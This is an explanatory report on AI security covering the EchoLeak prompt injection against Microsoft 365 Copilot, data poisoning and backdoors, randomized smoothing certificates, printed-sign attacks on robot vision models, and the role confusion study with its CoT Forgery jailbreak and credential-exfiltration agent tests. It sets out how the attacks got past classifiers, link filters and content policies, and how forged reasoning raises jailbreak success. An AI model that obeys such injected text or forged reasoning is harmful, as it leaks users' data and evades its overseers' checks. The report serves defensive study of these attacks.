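# Protecting AI systems against manipulated inputs and corrupted reasoning

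## What intrusion defence covers and what it leaves open

Computer security has long concentrated on intrusion, meaning unauthorised access to a system, for example with a stolen password or through a software flaw. Logins, file permissions, encryption and malware scanners exist to stop intruders or limit the damage they do. AI systems need these defences as much as other systems do. But someone can make an AI system act wrongly without breaking in, by writing text that the system will read, feeding a false premise into its reasoning, or planting material in its training data. Sometimes there is no attacker, and the system pursues an objective that its makers never meant to give it.

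A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files, shows that the usual defences may have little bearing on how an AI system leaks data. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security firm Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025, named it EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. Just by sending an employee an email, an outsider could get confidential text from the employee's files delivered to the outsider's server, without stealing a password and without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and that it was publicly announced on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. EchoLeak was a proof of concept, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim.

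### How the data got out

When an employee asks Copilot a question, software searches the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The attacker's email therefore had no effect until a question caused the search to return it. Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), describes how the team made this more likely by writing one very long email with sections on many subjects that staff commonly ask about, such as leave and onboarding, and repeating the instructions in each. Although the attack is called "zero-click", the victim still had to ask Copilot a question for which the search returned the email. This is ordinary office work, and nothing about it looks risky.

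The email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive information from everything else it had been reading, write that information into a web address on the attacker's server, and present the address as an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so displaying the answer would send the information to the attacker's server as part of the image request.

Microsoft had three safeguards against roughly this kind of attack. The first was a classifier (a program trained to sort texts, here into harmless and malicious) that screened incoming content for instructions aimed at Copilot. It let the email through because Aim Labs had phrased the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The second was a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the common way of writing a link and missed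 a rarer one that the same formatting language allows. The third was the browser's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the page may load images. The list included Microsoft Teams but not the attacker's domain. However, a Teams service would fetch any address passed to it, so the browser could reach the attacker's server through that service. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, with compliance as the pretext, and Copilot's answer left it out of its sources.

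The more conventional controls had even less to detect. Only the employee logged in, and Copilot opened only files that the employee was entitled to open. As heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out, Microsoft designed it to work this way. The email had no attachment for a malware scanner to check, and Reddy and Gujral assume that it would also pass the spam filter because it was plain text. The outgoing network request went to a Microsoft address. Each control worked as intended, but none of them tracks whom the assistant is acting for, and while producing this one answer it was acting for the sender of the email.

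Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of such an attack causing concrete data theft in a production system, but this overstates what happened, since no theft from a customer is on record. The route was not wholly new either. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 that also began with an email and ended with private data hidden in a link, though the user had to click on it. The software developer Willison (2025) classed EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already known from a dozen products. He attributes them all to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and some way of sending data out. Patching one route leaves that combination in place. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, which Microsoft has also fixed.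 In that case, the instructions sat in a link's address and the data again left in outbound requests.

### One sequence of text

The component that followed the email is a language model, which continues a sequence of text and which developers can train to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when it is connected to tools that let its output send messages, run code or change files. Copilot was barely an agent in this episode, since it could not send email by itself. Its answer still had a real-world effect because a browser acted on it.

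A model's context is everything it reads before it produces its next output. Copilot's context includes Microsoft's standing instructions, the employee's question, earlier turns of the conversation and whatever the search retrieved. Some of this is untrusted data, meaning content that someone other than the user or developer could have written. Software joins all the parts into a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to treat the parts differently, but the marks are also just tokens in the sequence. A prompt injection is text placed in the context to make the model do something its user or developer did not ask for. It is called indirect when it arrives in content the model retrieves, as in EchoLeak. The role confusion experiments examine why trained models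 so often obey text from the wrong source.

Security engineers tend to compare this problem to SQL injection, which looks very similar. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A badly written web application inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a query, so a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a query with gaps in it, and sends the values for the gaps separately. The instruction is fixed before the values arrive, so they can't become part of it, whatever the visitor types.

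In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating the two attacks as equivalent. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. This resembles SQL injection, in which data is executed as an instruction. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping two database operations apart, running a query and storing a value. They have no equivalent inside a language model, where "there is only ever 'next token'" and so no such separation to enforce.

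He worries that people who treat prompt injection as a familiar kind of vulnerability will look for a familiar fix, buy a product that claims to provide it, and assume the problem is solved. He would rather they thought of a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable. Designers should therefore assume that attackers will sometimes succeed and should limit the consequences, preferably with safeguards that do not themselves depend on a language model. He likes a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Where the remaining risk is intolerable, he suggests that a language model may be the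 wrong tool.

The rule on privileges would have stopped EchoLeak, since a Copilot with a stranger's email in its context could open only what the stranger could. It would also have stopped Copilot from comparing a customer's email with an internal document, which is much of what companies buy it for. Ravia reaches a similar diagnosis from the attacker's side. He calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", where instructions from an untrusted source make the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. He wants safeguards that detect this act rather than malicious wording.

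David C bases his pessimism on how the models work, not on a measurement, and says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". His argument seems sound for the model alone, but it does not rule out a separation enforced by ordinary software around the model, as in CaMeL, which has its own section. It also shows the weakness of some remedies that sound stronger than they are. Reddy and Gujral, for instance, say that a hard separation of trusted from untrusted content could have blocked EchoLeak, and suggest wrapping outside text in tags and instructing the model not to obey anything between them. That probably makes a successful injection less likely, as David C also thinks, but the tags and the instruction are text in the same sequence as the attack, so the separation exists only if the model follows them.

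### Authority, reasoning and values

In EchoLeak, an input gained authority that nobody gave it. A working system has to prevent this, so that an assistant may use an email to inform an answer without taking instructions from it.

A system that handles authority perfectly can still lack either of two other important properties. The first is uncorrupted reasoning. Suppose a bank uses a model to analyse markets, and someone supplies it with slanted reports over several weeks. None of the reports contains a command. The model uses them as evidence, as the bank wants it to, and its recommendations drift towards the conclusion the supplier wanted. The second property is that the system's decisions follow the values its operators intended. An agent might read only honest inputs, draw valid inferences from them, and use the result to pursue something its operators would have forbidden had they thought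 to mention it.

Attacks on any of these can come through the model's input data or its training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal study, distinguishes changes in a model's output by these two sources and notes that both kinds also occur without an adversary. A manipulated input, such as an email, doesn't change the model, so once the email is deleted, the next answer is unaffected. Investigators can also find the email and read it. Manipulating the training data, known as data poisoning, changes the model itself for everyone who uses it. The result may be a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so that the model behaves well in the developer's own trials.

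To achieve that persistence, the attacker must get material into the training data before training begins, which may be easier than it sounds. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a single security researcher placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from, and that users could then use this text to bypass the model's safety restrictions. The 250-document experiment, described later, measures how little material an attacker may need.

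### What counts as integrity

Security specialists disagree about how far the term "integrity" reaches. It belongs to the standard triad of information security, along with confidentiality and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted, and availability that the service stays up. EchoLeak fits this framework awkwardly. In the public vulnerability record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, Microsoft scores the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. Both rate the harm to confidentiality as high, but Microsoft rates the harm to integrity as low and the National Vulnerability Database as none. Ravia writes of a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity. The official scores fit the usual meaning of integrity better, because the attack altered no file. On that meaning, however,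 the triad covers only the resulting leak and not its cause, which was that an outsider directed the assistant through an email. If the same email had instead led Copilot to give an employee bad advice from intact files, there would not even have been a leak to score.

Banerjee and Aarne adapt the term "integrity" to AI, using it to mean that a system is free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. This requires protecting the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its training data, and the infrastructure for training and running it. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from a political slant, through backdoors, to what they call a secret loyalty, where the model secretly schemes for the attacker across many kinds of situations without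 needing a trigger. They think current models lack the situational awareness and agency for secret loyalties.

The definition fits attacks on training well, but it excludes EchoLeak, because an email in the model's context does not modify the weights, training data or infrastructure. It also excludes an objective that a developer's authorised training instils by accident, because nobody tampered with anything.

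Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, starts instead with legitimate inputs that corrupt reasoning. He reinterprets the triad so that "cognitive integrity" means accurate reasoning despite such inputs, and adds trust and autonomy as requirements. Trust is justified confidence in the system's knowledge claims, which requires traceable sources and independent verification. Autonomy means that users keep their own judgement. This framework covers both the slanted market reports and the employee who believes a manipulated answer. However, Aydin focuses on adversarial manipulation and largely leaves models whose objectives are wrong without any attacker to the field of AI safety.

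He supports the framework with 12,180 trials across seven AI architectures, comparing how often attacks succeeded with and without a defence. His measure of a defence is

η = 1 − (attack success rate with the defence) / (attack success rate without it)

so that 1 means complete protection, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means that the defence made matters worse. Aydin, an independent researcher, says that identical defences ranged from η = 0.96 to η = −1.35. Those two ends come from different weaknesses, which makes the contrast less striking than it sounds. The good result concerns emotional framing, where the median across models was only 0.02. The bad one concerns false claims planted in the context. There, prompts that told the model to verify its information had no effect at best, and at worst multiplied the errors by 2.35. That is still a useful warning that a sensible-sounding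 defence can backfire.

The risk scores he builds on these figures deserve less weight. He gives every weakness the same impact value, and his scaling assigns zero to the lowest of the seven. Identity confusion, in which a model adopts a role that overrides its restrictions, therefore scores zero inherent risk even though attacks exploiting it had a median success rate of about 22%.

Another proposal, from 2026, is to verify the reasoning process itself. In principle, this would expose a corrupted premise even when the answer looks plausible. But it works only to the extent that the reasoning can be inspected, and a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, may not include everything that influenced the answer.

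None of these definitions covers all three properties. The cases that follow require a wider definition, in which integrity means that a system's inputs, reasoning and objectives are all uncorrupted. Its drawback is that nobody can check all three with one instrument, whereas Banerjee and Aarne's narrower definition at least suggests where to look.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Under Article 15(5), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change what a system does, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning (manipulating pre-trained components used in training), adversarial examples (inputs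 designed to make a model commit a mistake), confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but it plausibly counts as an input designed to cause a mistake, and EchoLeak would in any case fit the general clause on third parties. Failures without an attacker fall mainly under Article 15(4), which calls for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article sets no threshold for compliance. Measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as those for use in education or employment, so a general office assistant would ordinarily not be covered.

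These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, and most of the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The law firm Garrigues gives 2 August 2028 for AI systems embedded in regulated products.

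### Tests, monitors, audits and proofs

Whether the motive is law or prudence, someone has to check that the measures work, and "checked" can mean very different things.

A test runs the system on chosen inputs and counts the failures. Aydin's trials and Aim Labs' email were both tests. One failure shows that a weakness exists, but a long run of successes shows only a low failure rate on similar inputs, and an attacker can try different ones.

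A monitor, such as Microsoft's classifier for incoming content, watches the system while it runs and raises an alarm or blocks an action. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, which may expose attackers before they succeed, since they usually need several attempts. Monitors can catch attacks that no tester foresaw if the attack looks different from normal use, but an attacker can word an attack to look normal, as in EchoLeak.

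An audit checks an AI system, or the records of its development, for problems that nobody has yet observed. Banerjee and Aarne describe auditors tracing the origin of training data, probing a model's behaviour from outside, and searching its weights for malicious patterns. An audit can establish that a model has a backdoor, but a search that finds none shows only how hard the auditors looked, unless the same methods are known to find backdoors planted as a test.

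A proof shows that no input of a stated kind can cause a stated failure, given certain assumptions. The parameterised query comes with this kind of guarantee, which is the only one of the four checks that can cover attacks nobody has imagined. Its weakness is that the stated guarantee may not cover everything its designers want. In EchoLeak, the content security policy allowed the browser to load images only from listed domains, and the browser followed that rule. But the people who drew up the list wanted to keep data from reaching strangers, which also required that none of the listed services forward requests.

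## Image classifiers with a proven limit on manipulation: randomized smoothing

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bus" or "stop sign". People can often change the label by altering the picture so slightly that nobody would notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change its label. The proof applies even to very large neural networks, but it covers only small alterations, and an attacker with a printer can easily make larger ones.

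### How an attacker finds the change

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. During training, software calculates the gradient of the classifier's error on a labelled picture, which is the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient for the pixel values instead and change the pixels in the direction that increases the error.

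A small change δ to a picture x changes the error L by about ∇L(x)·δ, which is the change in each value multiplied by that value's gradient, summed over all 150,528 values. If every value moves slightly in the direction that increases the error, the total can be large even though no single change is visible. The attacker changes the picture slightly in this way, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the label changes.

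Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance, point out that attacks using the model's weights are powerful but less realistic against deployed systems, whose owners usually keep the weights private. Without the weights, attackers can query the model many times, or craft the picture using a different model and hope that it also works on the target.

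*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites early findings by Biggio and colleagues from 2013 and by Szegedy and colleagues from 2014. The most successful response up to 2019 was adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. Even with adversarial training, a developer could say only that a particular attack had failed. Stronger attacks broke many other defences of the period, and the same has since happened with language models.

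### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier f and a picture x, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. It adds a random number to each value, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then runs f on the noisy copy and records the label. It repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f gives most often. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on them.

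Changing the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, by an amount that depends only on the length of δ relative to σ, and this limits how far the vote can swing. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used the idea to prove a guarantee, but a looser one. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

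Here R is the certified radius. The length of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. pA is the probability that f returns the most common label, A, on a noisy copy, or a lower bound on that probability. pB is the probability that f returns the second most common label, or an upper bound on it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

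With only two classes, pB = 1 − pA. The bell curve is symmetrical, so Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) = −Φ⁻¹(pA), and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.16 when pA is 0.99 and about 0.64 when pA is 0.90, so a drop of nine percentage points in pA shrinks the radius by almost half. More noise increases the radius for a given pA, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers pA.

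The proof assumes nothing about f except its vote shares. It asks which classifier with those shares would be the easiest to mislead with a given δ. In the two-class case, the answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with label A on the near side and the rival label on the far side. Measured along δ, the noise is a one-dimensional bell curve, so the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the picture for A to get its share of the vote. Moving the picture towards the boundary by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, cuts A's share to

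Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). With pA = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the vote, and only at a length of 1.16 could the vote be tied. Every other classifier with the same shares does at least as well, so the result holds for any network. It is also the best possible result of its kind, because vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

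### What the distance means in pixels

A change of length 1.0 could shift one pixel value across its full range of 255 brightness levels. According to Cohen and colleagues, it could instead shift ten values by 80 levels each, 100 by 25, or 1,000 by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, it would shift each by about two thirds of a level, which nobody could see. So the certified radii cover the nearly invisible changes that first worried researchers, as well as some conspicuous changes to a few pixels.

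### How sampling limits the claim

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 new ones to count how often f returned it. They derived a lower bound on pA from that count, with 99.9% confidence, and set pB to one minus that bound. If the bound was not above one half, the program abstained.

Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. This hardly matters for the 500 ImageNet pictures in their test, but a service that certified a million pictures could issue up to a thousand false certificates. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, no picture can get a radius above about 1.9.

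The proof also concerns the true majority label, which a running program has to estimate, usually from far fewer copies than a certificate uses. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. The program abstains when the vote is close. Within the certified radius, an attacker cannot make another label the true majority, but can sometimes make the vote so close that the program keeps abstaining. For a vehicle that needs an answer, this could be nearly as bad as a wrong label.

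### Certified accuracy and its cost

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at full resolution. The noise reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 67% at the noise level best for radius 0.5, and to 44% at the level best for radius 3.0.

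Later researchers found better ways to handle the noise. Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, in front of an ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses the choice of σ, since no single value suits both small and large radii. Its system uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ for each picture and another to label the picture. Each step has its own certified radius, and the final answer gets the smaller of the two.

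Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid sampling by building the network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. A change of length d in the picture can then move the scores by at most d, so the gap between the top score and the others gives a radius directly, with no chance of error. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with the first four rows taken from Sun and colleagues and the last from Hu and colleagues. "Multiscale" is a 2024 method by Jeong and Shin that also varies the noise.

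| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| LipNeXt (no sampling) | 41.0 | – | 22.4 | – | – |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but the older denoising method with σ fixed at 0.5 beats theirs at all three radii. Dual smoothing does not come first in any column of the table, but it does tolerably well in all of them with a single system. The best figures may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports beating the denoising approach by 5.3% on average across radii.

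Even so, the best method in the table certifies a correct answer at radius 1.0 for only about half of the pictures. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also drops. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6% accuracy for a BEiT-large classifier without noise, while the denoising method, which uses a classifier from the same family, gets 74.4% at best. LipNeXt loses much more accuracy in exchange for its certainty, although its 22.4% is well above the 14.2% of an earlier network of its type.

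Some methods need far more computation than others. On small pictures, dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds per certificate, against 14.1 for standard smoothing. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes for one ImageNet picture with an elaborate denoising method. They cut the average computation for denoising approaches by a factor of 85 by training one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, by approximating how noise passes through the network. Those certificates are presumably only as reliable as the approximation, a problem that standard smoothing avoids by counting votes.

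### Changes the proof does not cover

Outside the laboratory, the Euclidean length of a change is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Suppose a sticker on an object fills a square of 50 by 50 pixels in the camera's picture, about 5% of the area. If it changes each value there by half its range, the change has a length of about 43, dozens of times any radius in the table. Harmless changes can also exceed every radius. Brightening the whole picture by ten levels out of 255, which most people would hardly notice, is a change of length about 15, and a changed scene is further away still. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

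In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues made classifiers misread real stop signs by attaching patterns to them. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists this among more than a dozen physical attacks on camera systems. The patterns exploited quirks of a particular classifier. Some robots and experimental vehicles now use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. An attacker can simply write a command for such a model to read.

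Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path. They photographed the scene with the vehicle's camera and asked a model whether to stop or continue. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly chose to continue in about 4% of cases. A printed sign on the obstacle raised this to 88%, and a sign beside the path raised it to 92.5%. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with the sign beside the path. In one example, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as a reason to continue.

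The team had searched for effective wording, colours and placement by querying the models, without access to their weights. The wording mattered more than the appearance. In a simulated drone landing, poorly chosen wording in optimised colours misled GPT-4o in 6% of cases, well-chosen wording in plain black and white in 25.5%, and well-chosen wording in optimised colours in 73%.

Later work suggests that models differ widely. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They gave photographs of the table to three models and scored the resulting plans without moving the arm. Across 1,800 attack trials per model, the notes produced the outcome the attacker wanted in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with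 Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that only labelled a place never worked, while notes presented as coming from an operator or a safety system worked in more than half of the trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. Newer models may behave differently.

Covering all text in the picture before the model received it stopped every attack, but Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that this would also prevent a robot from reading a medicine label. Telling the model to ignore written instructions cut successful attacks by 75% to 100%, depending on the model, but the team did not test notes designed to get around that instruction.

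Smoothing would help little here, because noise that leaves a pedestrian recognisable will usually leave large letters legible too. If software applied smoothing to a choice between "stop" and "continue", it might even certify the wrong answer, because it would measure the radius from the picture that already contains the sign.

### Certifying text classifiers

Smoothing does not require pictures or Gaussian noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) presents it as a general recipe: choose a way to randomise the input, then work out how much an attacker's change can shift the resulting distribution. With text, one could hide words at random. Suppose a spam filter receives a 100-word message, labels it many times from ten randomly chosen words, and takes the majority label. An attacker who replaces five words affects a draw only if at least one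 of them is among the ten, which has a probability of

1 − C(95, 10)/C(100, 10) ≈ 0.42

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the filter answered "spam" in 95% of draws before the attack, it will still do so in at least 53% afterwards, so the majority is safe. With six replaced words, the bound drops to 47% and the guarantee is gone. As with pictures, the filter pays in accuracy, since it must judge each message from a tenth of its words.

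The number of changed words is an even worse measure of harm than the length of a change in pixels. Removing the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The right label may then change, and a certificate that it stays the same would guarantee a mistake. Attackers also do not have to stay close to an earlier message. In EchoLeak, Aim Labs got past Microsoft's classifier with a long email written from scratch, so a guarantee about five replaced words would have been irrelevant. Even a perfect filter would certify only its own label, and an assistant that writes free text or uses tools has no single label to certify. Formal guarantees for such assistants have instead come from the software around the model, as in CaMeL.

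## Why language models obey text from the wrong source: the role confusion experiments

The markers that separate a developer's rules, a user's question and a stranger's email in a model's context help only if the model uses them to identify the source of each piece of text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source mainly by how the text sounds. Attackers can therefore imitate the style of a trusted source, even though they usually can't insert the markers.

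### Role tags and the authority they carry

Engineers call the markers role tags. A system tag introduces the developer's standing instructions, which outrank everything else. A user tag introduces a request from the person using the system, which the model should follow unless it conflicts with the developer's instructions. A tool tag introduces a tool's output, such as a web page or an email, which the model should use as information but not obey. Two more tags mark the model's own writing, one for its reasoning and one for its answer. Reasoning has no official rank, but it may have the most influence, because a model writes it in order to act on the conclusions.

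The tags began as a formatting trick. Ye and colleagues recount in a longer write-up of the paper that, around 2020, a language model given a question might continue with another question. People got answers by formatting the text as a script, with a label for each speaker. Chat products later replaced the typed labels with special tokens that only the provider's software inserts. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to respect the ranking of roles, which they called the instruction hierarchy.

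An attacker might hide a command on a web page for an agent to upload a file of passwords. The agent might refuse because the command arrived as tool output, which has no authority, or because it resembles attacks from the agent's training. Ye and colleagues call these role perception and attack memorisation, a distinction they take from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. Role perception works however the attacker phrases the command, while attack memorisation works only against familiar attacks. Both lead to refusals, so counting refusals can't show which one is responsible, and Ye and colleagues instead examined the models' internals.

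### Reading the role from a model's activations

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from these numbers. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for a probe that reads roles, because the user's text both carries the user tag and sounds like a user. The probe could learn to detect either the tag or the style, and researchers couldn't tell which it had learned.

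Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five copies of each, one for every role. The copies differed only in their tags. Random filler kept a passage's position from giving the role away. For a token with activations h, the probe estimates the probability of role r as

P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s·h + b_s)

where the sum runs over all the roles s, and w_r and b_r are the weights and the constant that the probe learns for role r. The probability for the reasoning role is the token's reasoning score ("CoTness" in the paper), and the other roles have scores of the same kind. Since style was identical across the copies, the probe could learn only what the tags do to the activations.

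The researchers then ran the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, against 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers. With every tag removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning again scored 85%, and its user score was only 2%. Something in the wording affected the activations the same way the tag did.

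A larger test used 200 real conversations and four models. The table shows average scores, in per cent, for user-written text, first under the correct user tag and then under a tool tag, where a command hidden in a web page would appear.

| Model | User score, user tag | User score, tool tag | Tool score, tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
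| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

Changing the tag lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 points. If the tags alone determined the score, the middle column would be close to zero.

For the system role, the misleading cue was position. Ye and colleagues inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation with gpt-oss-20b. The prompt got a system score of about 5%, while untagged text at the beginning of the conversation scored close to 100%. This may help explain an older finding that swapping instructions between the system and user roles often leaves a model's behaviour unchanged.

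These scores do not show that the model has lost the information about the true tag. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so a high reasoning score means only that the activations look more like reasoning than like the other roles, along the directions the probe has learned. The probe could tell the tags apart on neutral text, so the information does enter the activations, and some of it may survive in a form that the probe misses. The paper's claim that the boundary "does not exist in latent space" (that is, in the activations) is therefore too strong. According to the write-up, fewer models separate reasoning from the other roles cleanly enough for this method, and gpt-oss-20b is an especially good case.

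A probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Researchers could test this directly by editing the activations without changing the text and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Ye and colleagues changed the text instead. This can show that style affects behaviour, but style could have some of its effect through something the probe does not measure.

### Forging the model's reasoning

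If style gives text authority over a model, attackers should gain the most by imitating the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues based an attack, CoT Forgery, on this idea. A second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a paragraph that sounds like the target's reasoning and concludes that the attacker's request is allowed. The attacker adds this paragraph to the request and sends it once, without access to the target's weights.

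The paper tests the forgery on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark. Without the forgery, the requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. With it, they succeeded about 60% of the time on average, with rates above 80% for gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and from 17% to 52% for the three sizes of GPT-5. The attack also worked on models from three Chinese developers, succeeding 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi K2 and 74% on MiniMax-M2. The paper also reports success rates of 0% to 4% for standard jailbreaks, but those figures come from OpenAI's own documents, so the comparison is looser.

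The quality of the forged argument hardly mattered. Plausible justifications succeeded 63% of the time and absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt, 60%. A model that weighed the paragraph as a stranger's argument ought to have found the absurd version much less persuasive. (False criteria for a decision are also the basis of the Criteria Attack, which has its own section.)

The second experiment tested agents that could run commands on a computer holding a file of credentials and were asked to summarise a Wikipedia page. Ye and colleagues hid a command in 100 such pages telling the agent to send the file to an outside server. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of trials with most of the models, and in 26% with gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%, depending on the model. These figures count attempts to send the file, whether or not the upload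 worked, so completed thefts may have been somewhat fewer.

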